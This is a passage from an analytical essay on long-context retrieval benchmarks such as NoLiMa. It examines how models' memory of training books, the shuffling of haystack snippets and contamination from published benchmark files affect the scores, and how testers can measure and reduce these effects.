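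The two studies also set different standards for recall. Xu and colleagues had their models write 500 tokens, and one early wrong token could change the rest of the text. Cooper and colleagues required only a 0.1% probability of 50 correct tokens, and an early error could not affect the rest of their calculation. At the same average probability per token, the probability of 500 correct tokens would be only 10⁻³⁰. Cooper and colleagues also used the best result from many overlapping starting points, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged over sequences at fixed offsets. Some passages that the smaller models failed to continue for 500 tokens might have passed the 50-token test.

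Together, varied copies and the more lenient test are a more convincing explanation than size. For test makers, the Llama results are the safer guide to famous books, because those models trained on real collections rather than identical copies. The position effect could matter more for an obscure book with only one edition.

If the position effect holds for such a book, a simpler way to get much of the benefit of shuffling would be to start an intact haystack at a random point, such as partway through chapter 7, which would also keep the story continuous. A haystack that starts on the book's first page is the most likely to match the start of a training sequence, and one that starts mid-chapter would seldom do so.

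### What snippets do to the three possible effects of memory

If the model remembers the filler, that memory could make it notice the needle more easily, overlook it, or answer from another part of the book. Short snippets probably weaken these effects to different degrees, though no experiment has measured by how much.

#### The needle stands out less

The needle may be one of the few unexpected passages in an intact, well-memorised book. It stands out less in a shuffled haystack, where the start of every snippet is also unexpected because the preceding text doesn't help the model predict which book comes next.

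A few lines into a snippet, however, the text can become predictable again. If snippets are about eight lines long, a needle inserted at a random line break will land inside a snippet, rather than at a join between two, about seven times out of eight, so it will usually interrupt a passage the model may know. Using snippets should reduce any advantage the model gets from memory, but may not remove it.

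#### The model has less of a story to follow

Shuffling snippets probably helps most by stopping a model from following a remembered story and overlooking the needle. The model can follow a remembered passage for at most 250 tokens before the haystack switches to another snippet, and after a few switches its memory of the book poorly predicts what comes next.

Shuffling the snippets doesn't stop a model from using its memory of the text within each one. If the needle interrupts a famous paragraph, the familiar words still surround it, so a model that has memorised the paragraph could detect the interruption. A tester could avoid this by placing needles only at the joins between snippets, but every needle would then sit next to a change of scene, which might make it easier or harder to find.

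#### Names from the books can still come to mind

Snippets offer the least protection against a wrong answer from another part of the book. A model can give such an answer by connecting the haystack with a book and recalling one of its characters, without reciting any text or knowing what happens next. The recognition experiments show that a short fragment can be enough for this. A NoLiMa haystack also draws on ten novels, so it could prompt the model to recall ten sets of characters, whereas an intact haystack usually comes from one novel.

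Shuffled snippets give the model fewer cues to any particular scene than continuous text does, so it may be less likely to recall a scene that seems to answer the question.

Chang and colleagues found direct evidence that models give memorised names for passages from other books. They compared names typical of the books GPT-4 had memorised best with an equal number typical of the books it had memorised least. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name for a passage from some other book, the name was nearly four times as likely to come from the first group as from the second. ChatGPT's errors showed almost the same pattern. A model may therefore wrongly answer with a name from a memorised book even when its haystack contains no snippet of that book.

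## What cutting and shuffling change besides memory

The fourth premise could still be false even if short snippets removed every effect of memory, because a needle may be easier or harder to find in jumbled text than in continuous text. Two experiments from 2025 found that other kinds of shuffling can change scores a lot.

### Shuffled essays were easier to search

The larger experiment is part of Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on haystacks made from Paul Graham's essays and from research papers. For each kind of text, they wrote a question and eight needles that answer it. The essay question is about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and in one needle that advice is to write every week. They also searched the haystacks to check that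 nothing else answered the questions.

Every haystack came in two versions, one with the sentences of each excerpt in their original order and one with the same sentences in random order. The shuffled version kept the topic and wording but had no line of argument. The team used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, which gave 88 prompts for each combination of needle, topic and version. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, after the team had adjusted the grading instructions until the model's grades matched those of human graders on more than 99% of a sample.

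All 18 models did better on the shuffled haystacks than on the intact essays, with every pairing of needles and haystacks. The researchers had thought the needle might be more noticeable in the intact essays, where it interrupts an argument. The result also counts against the idea that a needle is easier to find when it has higher surprisal than the text around it, because a sentence about a classmate should be more surprising in a coherent argument than among random sentences.

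The gain may be small. Chroma shows it in a chart without giving a figure, and a project page also titled *Context Rot*, evidently by one of the researchers, describes it as slight. The team's only explanation is that a text's structure may affect a model's attention.

Chroma sells search software for AI systems, which finds relevant passages so a model doesn't have to read everything. It therefore has a commercial interest in its main finding, that models get less reliable as inputs grow. The shuffling result does little to help Chroma sell its software, and the researchers did not expect it. They released their code, so others can check the result.

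The choice of texts is a bigger problem for the question of memory. Graham's essays have been the standard haystack since the original needle test, and the models had probably trained on them. If remembering an essay makes a model overlook an inserted sentence, shuffling would raise the score by disrupting that memory, as a test maker would want. Chroma had no unseen text for comparison, so its result could come from memory, the change in structure or both.

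### Needles that resemble the haystack

Snippet concatenation also changes the text around a needle, because it replaces one book with pieces of ten. Another Chroma experiment suggests that this could matter. The team placed each needle, about either writing advice or search software, once in a haystack of related text and once in a haystack of unrelated text.

They measured the resemblance with embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

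cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. For each needle, the team found the five most similar passages in the haystack and averaged their similarities to the needle, using five embedding models.

| Haystack | Similarity of writing needles | Similarity of search needles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
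| Graham's essays | 0.529 | 0.368 | Models did clearly better on the search needles |
| Research papers | 0.394 | 0.654 | Little difference |

In the essays, the unrelated needles were easier to find than the related ones, as one would expect if a needle can blend into its surroundings. In the papers, the gap in similarity was larger (0.26, against 0.16 in the essays), but it hardly affected the scores. Chroma acknowledges that two topics are too few to establish a rule.

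An intact novel has one setting and one set of characters. Snippets from ten novels cover more subjects, so a few of them are more likely to resemble any given needle, but the text right around the needle is less likely to match it. Nobody has measured which effect matters more in NoLiMa. Resemblance can matter a great deal when much of the haystack resembles the needle. *Logic Haystacks* (2026) tested models on uniform, simplified English in which the irrelevant sentences were hard to tell from the evidence, and the models' ability to find the evidence was already collapsing at 128 sentences.

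### Court opinions the models had not seen

A tester can rule out memory by shuffling text that is newer than the models. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) did this with American court opinions that became public after 1 July 2024, later than the training cutoffs of the five models it tested.

The models answered three sets of simple questions, each with two possible answers. For 62 opinions, they had to say whether the court had affirmed or reversed the earlier decision. For another 62 cases, they had to say whether the text mentioned a particular author, such as Karen Moore. In the last set, they had to say whether each of 100 citations appeared in the opinion. Half of the citations were real, and half were made by swapping two digits of a real one. Blind guessing would score about 50% on all of these questions. Without the opinions, the models scored between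 48.4% and 51.6%, so they evidently did not know the answers already.

Srikumar and colleagues then gave the models each opinion in three versions, with the text intact, shuffled within small windows, and shuffled across the whole document.

| Model | Intact | Local shuffle | Global shuffle | Gain from global shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.607 | 0.871 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.652 | 0.893 | 0.138 |
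| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.658 | 0.559 | 0.806 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.868 | 0.736 | 0.961 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.810 | 0.697 | 0.903 | 0.093 |

Every model scored lower on locally shuffled opinions than on intact ones, and highest on globally shuffled ones. Raw scores understate these differences because a model can guess correctly between two options. After correction for guessing, GPT-4o scored about 45% on intact opinions, 21% after a local shuffle and 74% after a global one.

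The models had never seen the opinions, so memory cannot explain the gain. Shuffling can therefore raise a score on its own, and a higher score on shuffled novels does not necessarily come from removing memory.

The gap also widened with length for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose error rate rose 3.1 times as fast on intact opinions as on globally shuffled ones. A benchmark with the same bias would overstate how well models handle long ordinary documents, especially at the lengths it was designed to test.

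Srikumar and colleagues suggest that models use the connections between sentences to read a coherent text, and search directly for the answer when those connections are missing. A local shuffle would then be the worst case, because it disrupts this reading but leaves enough structure for the model to continue with it. They did not examine the models' internal workings, and they say other mechanisms may be involved.

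A simpler explanation may be that shuffling changed the task. To decide whether a court affirmed a decision, a model normally has to follow the opinion, and the account of the losing side's arguments may mislead it. In a jumble of words, it can only look for "affirm" or "reverse". The team chose opinions in which the word for the decision appears once, so spotting that word is enough. This explanation fits the question about decisions better than the one about citations, because finding a citation means spotting a string of characters even in an intact opinion.

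The study is also small. A score of 72% on 62 cases has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so for a single model on one of these tasks, a gain of 15 points would be only about twice its standard error. All five models changed in the same direction, but they read the same documents, so their results are not independent. The size of the effect is also in some doubt, because the scores in the table imply that error rates were 1.8 to 3.4 times as high on intact opinions as on globally shuffled ones, while the paper elsewhere gives a factor of 1.2 to 2. All five models have since been replaced.

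The five models ranked in the same order in all three conditions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Llama 3.1 8B last, so a change in difficulty may matter little for a benchmark that only ranks models. The change in difficulty still affected the gaps between their scores. DeepSeek-V3 led GPT-4o by 8.7 points on intact opinions and by 3.2 points after a global shuffle.

### Why 250-token snippets may behave differently

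Neither experiment used anything like NoLiMa's snippets. If sentences average 25 tokens, Chroma's shuffling creates about 2,400 random breaks between sentences in a 60,000-token haystack, while using 250-token snippets creates only about 240. Within a snippet, a pronoun still refers to someone in the previous sentence and a reply still follows its question.

Srikumar and colleagues do not state what they moved in the global shuffle, but their formula suggests that it was single words. They describe the information that a context c gives about a word w by the pointwise mutual information,

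PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))]

which compares how often the word and the context occur together with how often they would by chance. They set this to zero for the global shuffle, on the grounds that every word is then equally likely to appear in any context. That would not be true of shuffled sentences or paragraphs, in which most words keep their neighbours.

The contrast between the local and global shuffles matters more than the size of either one's effect. A local shuffle disrupts the order of nearby text but keeps the document's overall order, whereas snippet concatenation keeps the text within each snippet in order but disrupts the overall order. Snippet concatenation is therefore neither a milder global shuffle nor a stronger local one, so the results on court opinions do not show whether it would raise or lower a score.

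The test closest to NoLiMa's procedure comes from research on memory for the order of events. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, a public-domain novel of about 93,000 tokens. They showed the models two 50-word passages and asked which had come first. They repeated the test on four versions of the novel, each made by dividing the text into four-sentence blocks and shuffling the blocks. These blocks are shorter than most of NoLiMa's snippets, but they keep some local order.

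Both models did better when the passages were further apart, reaching at least 70% for distant pairs, and shuffling made no statistically significant difference. The team concluded that the models mostly tracked position in the text and did not need the plot. They traced this ability to a single attention head, one of many components that look up information from earlier in the input.

A model that remembered the plot could use it to put passages from the intact novel in order, but in a shuffled version, where the murder might come after its solution, that knowledge would often lead it to the wrong answer. If the models had relied heavily on remembering the plot, shuffling should have lowered their scores. It did not noticeably do so, which suggests that the models used the supplied text, at least for this task.

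This only weakly supports the fourth premise. The researchers divided the intact novel's 296 pairs by distance before comparing scores, so they could have missed a difference of several points. Judging order is also a different task from finding a needle, and the blocks all came from one novel, whereas NoLiMa mixes ten.

| Test | Order of nearby text | Order of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Srikumar and colleagues, local shuffle | disrupted | kept |
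| Srikumar and colleagues, global shuffle | destroyed | destroyed |
| Chroma, shuffled sentences | kept only within sentences | destroyed |
| Pink and colleagues, four-sentence blocks | mostly kept | destroyed |
| NoLiMa, snippets under 250 tokens | mostly kept | destroyed |

### What later studies say about filler

No known published study has repeated Chroma's comparison on models from 2026. Several studies of other properties of filler suggest that its effect depends heavily on the task.

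One possible mechanism is competition for attention. When a model produces an answer, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the evidence as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the attention score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose that 32,000 tokens of filler each score 12 below the evidence. Each has a weight of e⁻¹², or about 1/163,000 of the evidence's, and all of them together have about a fifth of it. The evidence keeps 84% of the attention. A single rival that scores as high as the evidence would reduce that to 46%.

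Liu's experiments fit this pattern. The needle gave a secret code, such as 4821 for "the river". Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was similar statements about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code. Across five small models, attention on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the models' confidence in the right answer fell, while input length accounted for at most 8%.

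Neither random words, which have no order, nor a repeated sentence, which is perfectly regular, did any harm as filler. Shuffling may therefore matter little when the filler contains no rival answers and the question repeats the needle's words, as Liu's did. NoLiMa removes rival answers but also removes the matching words, so its needles probably start with a lower score s* and ordinary filler can compete with them. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the link with accuracy may not be causal. Still, repeating the measurement on intact and shuffled haystacks would be an easy way to look for an explanation of Chroma's result in open-weight models.

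Shuffling could also increase competition by scattering similar passages. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes a task in which a model must find an alphabetically sorted sequence among decoys that are almost sorted. Scattered decoys made the task much harder, but when the researchers put the decoys next to the correct sequence, performance recovered completely and sometimes exceeded its level without decoys. In an intact novel, passages about a journey to Germany probably sit together in a chapter or two. Cutting and shuffling would scatter them, which might make a needle about Dresden harder to find.

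Shuffling clearly hurts performance when an answer depends on several sentences. *eTracer* (2026) describes a system that finds evidence for or against a statement. Shuffling the source text lowered the system's score for detecting contradictions by a relative 21.1%, with similar results across three random orders. The effect of shuffling whole documents varies by model. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) compared documents in the order a search engine had ranked them with the same documents in random order. The Gemma 3 models did better with the ranked order, and their advantage grew with the length of the input, while some other models did worse with it.

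Newer models are still sensitive to what the filler contains. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid a school mathematics problem among other problems in 8,000 tokens of text. When the other problems came with worked solutions, GLM-5.1 did equally well whether the hidden problem was in the middle or at the end. Without the solutions, it scored 100% when the hidden problem was at the end and 64% when it was in the middle. Each score comes from only 50 problems, but a 36-point drop is far more than chance would explain.

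### Seen and unseen books, intact and in snippets

A tester can separate memory from the other effects of cutting by presenting both memorised and unseen books, each intact and in snippets. Using the same needles and questions throughout gives four scores. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Intact | In snippets | Change from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen books | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Unseen books | 55 | 68 | +13 |
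| Memory gap (seen minus unseen) | 5 | 2 | −3 |

In this example, familiarity is worth 5 points when the books are intact and 2 points in snippets, so cutting removes 3 of the 5 points. The same figure comes from comparing the two changes:

(70 − 60) − (68 − 55) = −3

Cutting also raises the score on unseen books by 13 points, and memory plays no part in this increase. The fourth premise assumes that there is no such effect.

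Memory raised the model's score on seen books by 5 points, but a tester with only the top row would probably think it had lowered the score by 10, because the score rises from 60 to 70 after shuffling. The shuffled score is also a worse estimate of how well the model finds a needle in an unfamiliar continuous book. The right figure for that is 55, which the intact familiar books overstate by 5 points and the snippets by 15.

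Other results would support shuffling. If the seen books fell from 60 to 55 and the unseen ones stayed at 55, cutting would have removed the effect of memory and changed nothing else. If all four scores were the same, neither memory nor cutting would matter for that model and task. Running the experiment on several models would also test the assumption in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* that familiar filler raises every model's score equally.

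The calculation assumes that, apart from memory, cutting affects old and new books in the same way. That may be false, because a Victorian novel with 400-token paragraphs would lose more of its structure in 250-token snippets than a recent thriller with short paragraphs. A tester could check this with a second model that has memorised none of the books. Cutting should change that model's scores by about the same amount for both groups, and any larger difference would come from the books themselves.

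NoLiMa's procedure also makes two changes at once, since it breaks up the order of each book and mixes ten books together. Adding haystacks of shuffled snippets from a single novel would show which change matters. The needles would have to be hard enough for models to miss a fair number, because cutting the books up could not raise scores much if they were already close to 100%.

Individual answers may also change even when the average barely does. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before ordinary test questions. GPT-5.4's average score on one test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by only 2.1 points, but its score on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 26.2 points. Other questions became easier. A different kind of filler affected a partly different set of questions. A needle that a model finds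 in snippets but misses in the intact book is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the tester would need to repeat each question with several haystacks.

The sample would have to be large. The 3-point effect in the example is a difference between two differences, so its uncertainty combines that of all four scores. If each score has a standard error of e and the four are independent, the result has a standard error of

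√(e² + e² + e² + e²) = 2e

For 3 points to be at least twice the standard error, the standard error of each score, e, must be no more than 0.75 points. At a score of about 60%, that takes roughly 4,300 independent tests for each of the four scores. Using the same needles throughout would reduce the number, because differences in their difficulty would partly cancel. But the tester would also need many separate haystacks, and therefore many books of both kinds, including many newer than the model.

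## Contamination from the benchmark's own published files

Shuffling works only while a model has not been trained on the snippets in their new order, and Modarressi and colleagues published that order. Their repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, contains the source books, the shuffled haystacks from the evaluation, and the needles and questions. Developers who collected training data after the 2025 release may have trained their models on all of it.

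The 12 models in the first version of the paper came out before the files did, so this cannot have affected their scores. It could affect newer ones, and researchers still use the benchmark. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, from November 2026, uses it to compare several methods on the same two models. Contamination would matter less there than when comparing an old model with a new one, because all the methods start from the same weights.

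### What a model could learn from the files

A model trained on the published files could learn the haystacks themselves. The books were already available elsewhere, so the files add only the order of the snippets. Each of the five haystacks has at least 239 joins between snippets, which gives about 1,200 places where one passage follows another only in these files. A model that had memorised the joins could predict the shuffled text as it might predict an intact novel, and any effect of memory on the score could return.

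That would probably take many copies. Exact reproduction first appeared at 16 copies in *Hubble*'s 100-billion-token training set, which would be equivalent to 2,400 copies in a 15-trillion-token set. Larger models need fewer copies, but people have little reason to repost 60,000 tokens of jumbled text from novels.

The question and needle pairs are short, so they spread much more easily. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a paper on helping models find information in long texts, reprints the needle about the Semper Opera House with its question about Dresden. Chroma reprints another, in which Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum and the question is who has been to Helsinki. The repository also has six needle files: the main set, the ten hardest pairs and four variations on the main set. If each variation covers the whole set, every needle appears at least five times in the repository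 alone.

A model also has fewer than 58 associations to learn, because Modarressi and colleagues built the 58 pairs from 28 pairs of keywords, such as "Dresden" and "Semper Opera House". A model that had learned to connect a Dresden question with the opera house could look for "Semper Opera House" in the text. It would still have to find the needle and read the name, but the test would be much closer to an ordinary needle test.

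A short-context score might not reveal this contamination. GPT-4o already had a base score of 99.3%, so a model like it could gain almost nothing at short lengths. The gain would appear at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, where the model would seem better at using long inputs.

Finally, a model could learn the answers, which are the characters' names. Modarressi and colleagues wrote each needle as a template and filled its empty slot with a name drawn at random from a pool. This protects against memorised answers only if each new evaluation draws the names again. If the needle file stores names already filled in, or the script uses a fixed random seed, every model gets the same names, so anyone rerunning the test should check for both.

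A contaminated model might answer "Yuki" whatever the haystack contains, because the name appears in both of the reprinted examples. A tester can check for this by asking who has been to Dresden without supplying any text, since a model that has not seen the benchmark has no basis for answering "Yuki".

The repository keeps the needles and the haystacks in separate files, so no single file there needs to contain a complete test. But a team that posts full logs of its evaluation would put the haystack, the needle, the question and the correct name in one document.

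### What a regenerated version repairs

The repository's guide says the books can be used to make new shuffled haystacks, and doing so removes any advantage from knowing the published order. Even if snippets could begin and end only at line breaks, the ten books would have about 16,700 places to cut, and so about 280 million possible joins. A new haystack with 239 joins would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of repeating any of the 1,200 published joins.

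The wording inside the snippets stays as familiar as before. The five published haystacks already contain nearly half the text of a minimum-length book, so a model could have seen much of a new haystack both in the original book and in NoLiMa's files.

| What the model has learned | New haystacks from the same books | New names | New question and needle pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the snippets | removed | remains | remains |
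| Wording of the books | remains | remains | remains |
| Link between question and needle | remains | remains | removed |
| Name that answers the question | remains | removed | removed if the names are new too |

Banerjee and colleagues kept two of NoLiMa's original groups of needles, so their new haystacks fix only the problem in the first row unless they also drew new names. Because they require citations, a model that gave a memorised name without finding the needle would fail that part of the test, but one that had learned which landmark to look for would pass it.

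Only new pairs would remove the learned links, but the test maker would then have to run both of NoLiMa's filters again and repeat the manual check. A passage that doesn't interfere with a question about Dresden might answer a new question about Lisbon.

New pairs may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which would invalidate comparisons with published scores. Testing models from before the release can measure the difference in difficulty without any contamination. Suppose an older model scores 70% on the old pairs and 65% on the new ones, while a newer model scores 85% and 70%. The newer model's drop is 10 points larger, which contamination could explain. This assumes that the new pairs are harder by the same amount for both models, which may be false if one of them knows more about the new landmarks.

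### Knowledge that the test requires

Chroma classifies 42 of NoLiMa's 58 pairs (72.4%) as needing outside knowledge, such as the fact that the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki. It objects that the benchmark therefore tests this knowledge as well as matching by meaning. Chroma's researchers wanted to study the matching on its own, so they wrote needles that depend less on such facts.

This criticism concerns what NoLiMa measures, and it would apply even if nobody had trained a model on the benchmark's files. A model that learned from a travel guide that the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki has the knowledge the test assumes. It becomes contaminated when it learns that a benchmark asks about Helsinki and hides the answer next to a mention of Kiasma.

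The base score partly allows for missing knowledge, since a model that doesn't know where the museum is should fail in short contexts too. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had a base score of 76.7%, so a successor of the same size that trained on the published pairs could learn some missing facts from them. Its base score would rise, and the tester could not tell whether it had learned those facts from the benchmark or from other training data.

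### What models gain from training on test questions

No known published experiment has trained a model on NoLiMa's files and measured the effect. The closest evidence comes from *Hubble*, for which Wei and colleagues inserted questions and correct answers from several standard tests into the training data, along with the book passages.

In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy in the training data raised accuracy on three of the tests: PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (how an everyday situation continues) and PIQA (practical physics). The same share of a 15-trillion-token training set would be 150 copies, which is plausible for a popular benchmark but less so for NoLiMa.

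The gains mostly did not carry over to unseen questions from the same tests. The models improved slightly on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, but got worse on WinoGrande. Training on part of a test evidently taught them particular answers more than the task.

The WinoGrande results show how narrow that learning can be. Each item is a sentence like "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too large," with two possible words to fill the blank. Each sentence has a twin in which a small change, such as "small" for "large", reverses the answer. Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence from each pair. The models then did worse on the twins than on unfamiliar sentences, probably because they gave the answer they had memorised for the nearly identical wording.

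Changing the format had a similar effect. Wei and colleagues planted some items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the models in the other format, accuracy was lower on the planted items than on unseen ones. Accuracy on items planted as multiple-choice questions and tested as fill-in-the-blank questions also fell as the number of copies rose.

A NoLiMa needle with a new name resembles a WinoGrande twin, with nearly the same wording but a different answer. A model that had memorised "Yuki" might therefore score lower on a regenerated version than a model that had never seen the test. The comparison is loose because the correct name appears in NoLiMa's haystack, whereas in WinoGrande the model has to work out the answer.

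Results on another test in the same study, ELLie, suggest the opposite. ELLie measures whether a model understands sentences with words left out, and many of its items share a first sentence but have different questions about it. The standard models scored close to zero. The models trained on planted items scored above 50% even on items that had never appeared in training, because other items with the same first sentence had. Regenerated NoLiMa tests that keep the 58 pairs have the same needles and questions as the originals, so some of the benefit of training on the originals could also carry over.

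#### Rewording the pairs

A test maker might hope to fix the pairs by rewording them. Wei and colleagues tried something similar with MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. They trained two models on questions that GPT-4.1 mini had reworded, and neither scored better than chance on the originals.

However, these models were probably too weak for the result to be reassuring. The standard 8-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training scored only 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A stronger model might recognise a reworded question and use what it had learned.

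In the same experiment, rewording gave very little protection for invented biographies. Given the rest of a biography and a list of options, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded copies picked the missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on reworded copies did better than the other model in some tests. Varied wording seems to have helped it store the facts in a more flexible form.

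A model would learn a link between two names from NoLiMa's pairs, which is closer to a biographical fact than to an exam answer. A needle saying that someone's flat overlooks the Semper Opera House would probably trigger the same link. To remove the link, the test maker would need different landmarks and cities.

### Detecting and removing contamination

A tester who suspects contamination could look for signs of it in the model's probabilities. Wei and colleagues compared four methods for telling planted text from similar unseen text. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random planted item above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For MMLU questions in the largest model, the best method scored only 0.58 when a question had appeared once, 0.73 at four copies, 0.94 at 16 and 1.0 at 64.

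A few copies can therefore go undetected. The figures make it plausible that so few copies still raise scores, but they don't prove it, because the models that gained from one copy had less training data than this one. Like probabilistic extraction, these methods generally require open-weight models.

NoLiMa's shuffling allows a more specific check for contamination from the haystacks. Ordinary text gives a model no way to predict which snippet follows another in the shuffled order. If a model gave clearly higher probabilities to the published continuations than to other snippets from the same books, it must have trained on the haystacks or a copy of them. The check would not detect a model that had seen only the needle files.

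Developers cannot easily remove such text from a model after training. Wei and colleagues used book passages and biographies to test three unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model so that it forgets chosen material. None made the model forget the chosen texts without also damaging its memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

### Publishing or withholding the files

Publication lets other people check a benchmark. Chroma could count the pairs that need outside knowledge because the pairs were public, and anyone could run the missing comparison between intact and shuffled books because the books are public too. In one condition, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* uses the benchmark's own labels to mark the needle for the model, to see how much better it would do if it always knew where the evidence was. Wei and colleagues found the repeated first sentences in ELLie by examining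 its items, which had passed an automatic check for duplicates. A flaw like that could have stayed hidden in a private test.

However, nobody can take back a published pair. NoLiMa's licence allows non-commercial research but prohibits commercial use of the needles and code, which gives companies a reason to leave them out of training data. It cannot stop a crawler from collecting a paper that reprints them. Chroma's researchers wrote their needles by hand to avoid contamination, but then released everything needed to repeat the experiments, so later models could have been trained on those needles.

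Keeping a benchmark's data private avoids most of this contamination, and Karpinska and colleagues do this with their benchmark of questions about novels. Outsiders then have to trust the scores and ask the benchmark's owners to evaluate new models. The data is also not completely private, since testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

A test maker can divide the material instead, by publishing the books, the code and some of the pairs and keeping the other pairs private. A model that did much better on the public pairs would be under suspicion. NoLiMa is small for this purpose. If the maker published 29 of the 58 pairs, and a model's accuracy on individual pairs had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of

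25 × √(1/29 + 1/29) = 6.6 points

Contamination would have to add about 13 points to be distinguishable from the ordinary variation between pairs. With 200 pairs in each half, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points, and a gain of 5 points would be detectable.

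## Other ways to keep memory out of the score

Shuffling snippets leaves a book's wording in place, so excluding memory more completely requires changing the text or the questions. Researchers have tried newly published books, altered books and generated text, and have removed questions that a model can answer without the book. Most of these methods come from tests that ask about the book itself, and some have no effect when the book is only filler.

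### New books

Karpinska and colleagues built their benchmark, NoCha, mainly from books that the models had probably not seen. It covers 63 books from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them fiction, and four classics: *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables*, *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and *The Great Gatsby*. The books average 127,000 tokens and take at least eight to ten hours each to read, so the group recruited people who had already read them to write 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false.

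The two claims in a pair concern the same event and differ only in the false information. One example of a good false claim in the writers' instructions is that Martha marries Jonathan Strong despite her romantic ties with Patrick. She actually marries Jonathan before her romance with Patrick begins. A model that found only the marriage and the romance in the text might well accept the claim.

The model receives the whole book with one claim and answers true or false, then does the same with the other claim. It earns credit only if it judges both correctly. Blind guessing is right half the time on each claim, so it succeeds on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs. A preference for one answer lowers this further. If a model answers "true" with probability t whatever the claim is, its chance of getting both right is

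P(both right) = t × (1 − t)

Each pair contains one true claim and one false claim, and a model must judge both correctly to get the pair right. A model that guesses "true" with probability t, independently for each claim, gets a pair right with probability t(1 − t). This is highest at t = 0.5, where it equals 25%, and falls to 16% at t = 0.8. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs. All five open-weight models in the study scored below 25%.

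GPT-4o did best, getting both claims right in 55.8% of pairs, though it judged 76.7% of the individual claims correctly. Readers who checked a sample of claims written by others agreed with the intended answers 97% of the time. Pair scoring should limit the benefit of a vague memory, because knowing the general plot is seldom enough to tell which of two nearly identical claims is true. Test makers could therefore use it with old books.

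#### Scores on the classics

The classics were almost certainly in the models' training data, so they allow a rough comparison between familiar and unfamiliar books. The table shows the share of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Classics | Pairs about classics | Books from 2023 | Books from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 15 | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.7% | 15 | 39.5% | 39.6% |
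| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% | 48 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9% | 48 | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.9% | 48 | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.2% | 48 | 37.4% | 30.7% |

The two GPT-4 models did much better on the classics, but *The Great Gatsby* was the only classic short enough for their context windows. Both scores therefore depend on the same 15 pairs of claims about one book, so each has a standard error of about 12 points. Memory is a plausible explanation, since *The Great Gatsby* is among the books that Llama models have memorised best. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 19 points worse on the classics than on the new books, so either memory did not help it or the claims about the classics were harder.

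Karpinska and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all six systems and found no significant effect of publication date, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. If a system gets 40% of pairs about classics right, its score on new books could be anywhere from about 30% to 59% by these estimates.

The classics caused problems for the human readers too. One writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film of it, so the group had to recheck all the claims about classics. None of the new books in the main set had been made into a film yet.

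#### New books as filler

NoCha also shows that unfamiliar filler can lower scores considerably. It includes collections of short stories, and when a claim concerns one story, the others are effectively filler. On 25 pairs about recent stories, Claude 3 Opus scored 72% when it received only the relevant story and 32% when it received the whole collection. GPT-4o fell from 72% to 48% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 64% to 56%. The models had probably seen few if any of these stories in training, so a low score with Balzac as filler is weak evidence that remembering Balzac caused it.

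#### Cost, copyright and age

Creating and checking the pairs cost $3,330, and running the models cost about $8,000. Two of the researchers also spent about 160 hours each working with the writers, who found it hard to produce good claims after the first 10 to 15 pairs for a book. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues write in *Too Long, Didn't Model* that benchmarks based on novels stay small because manual annotation is expensive.

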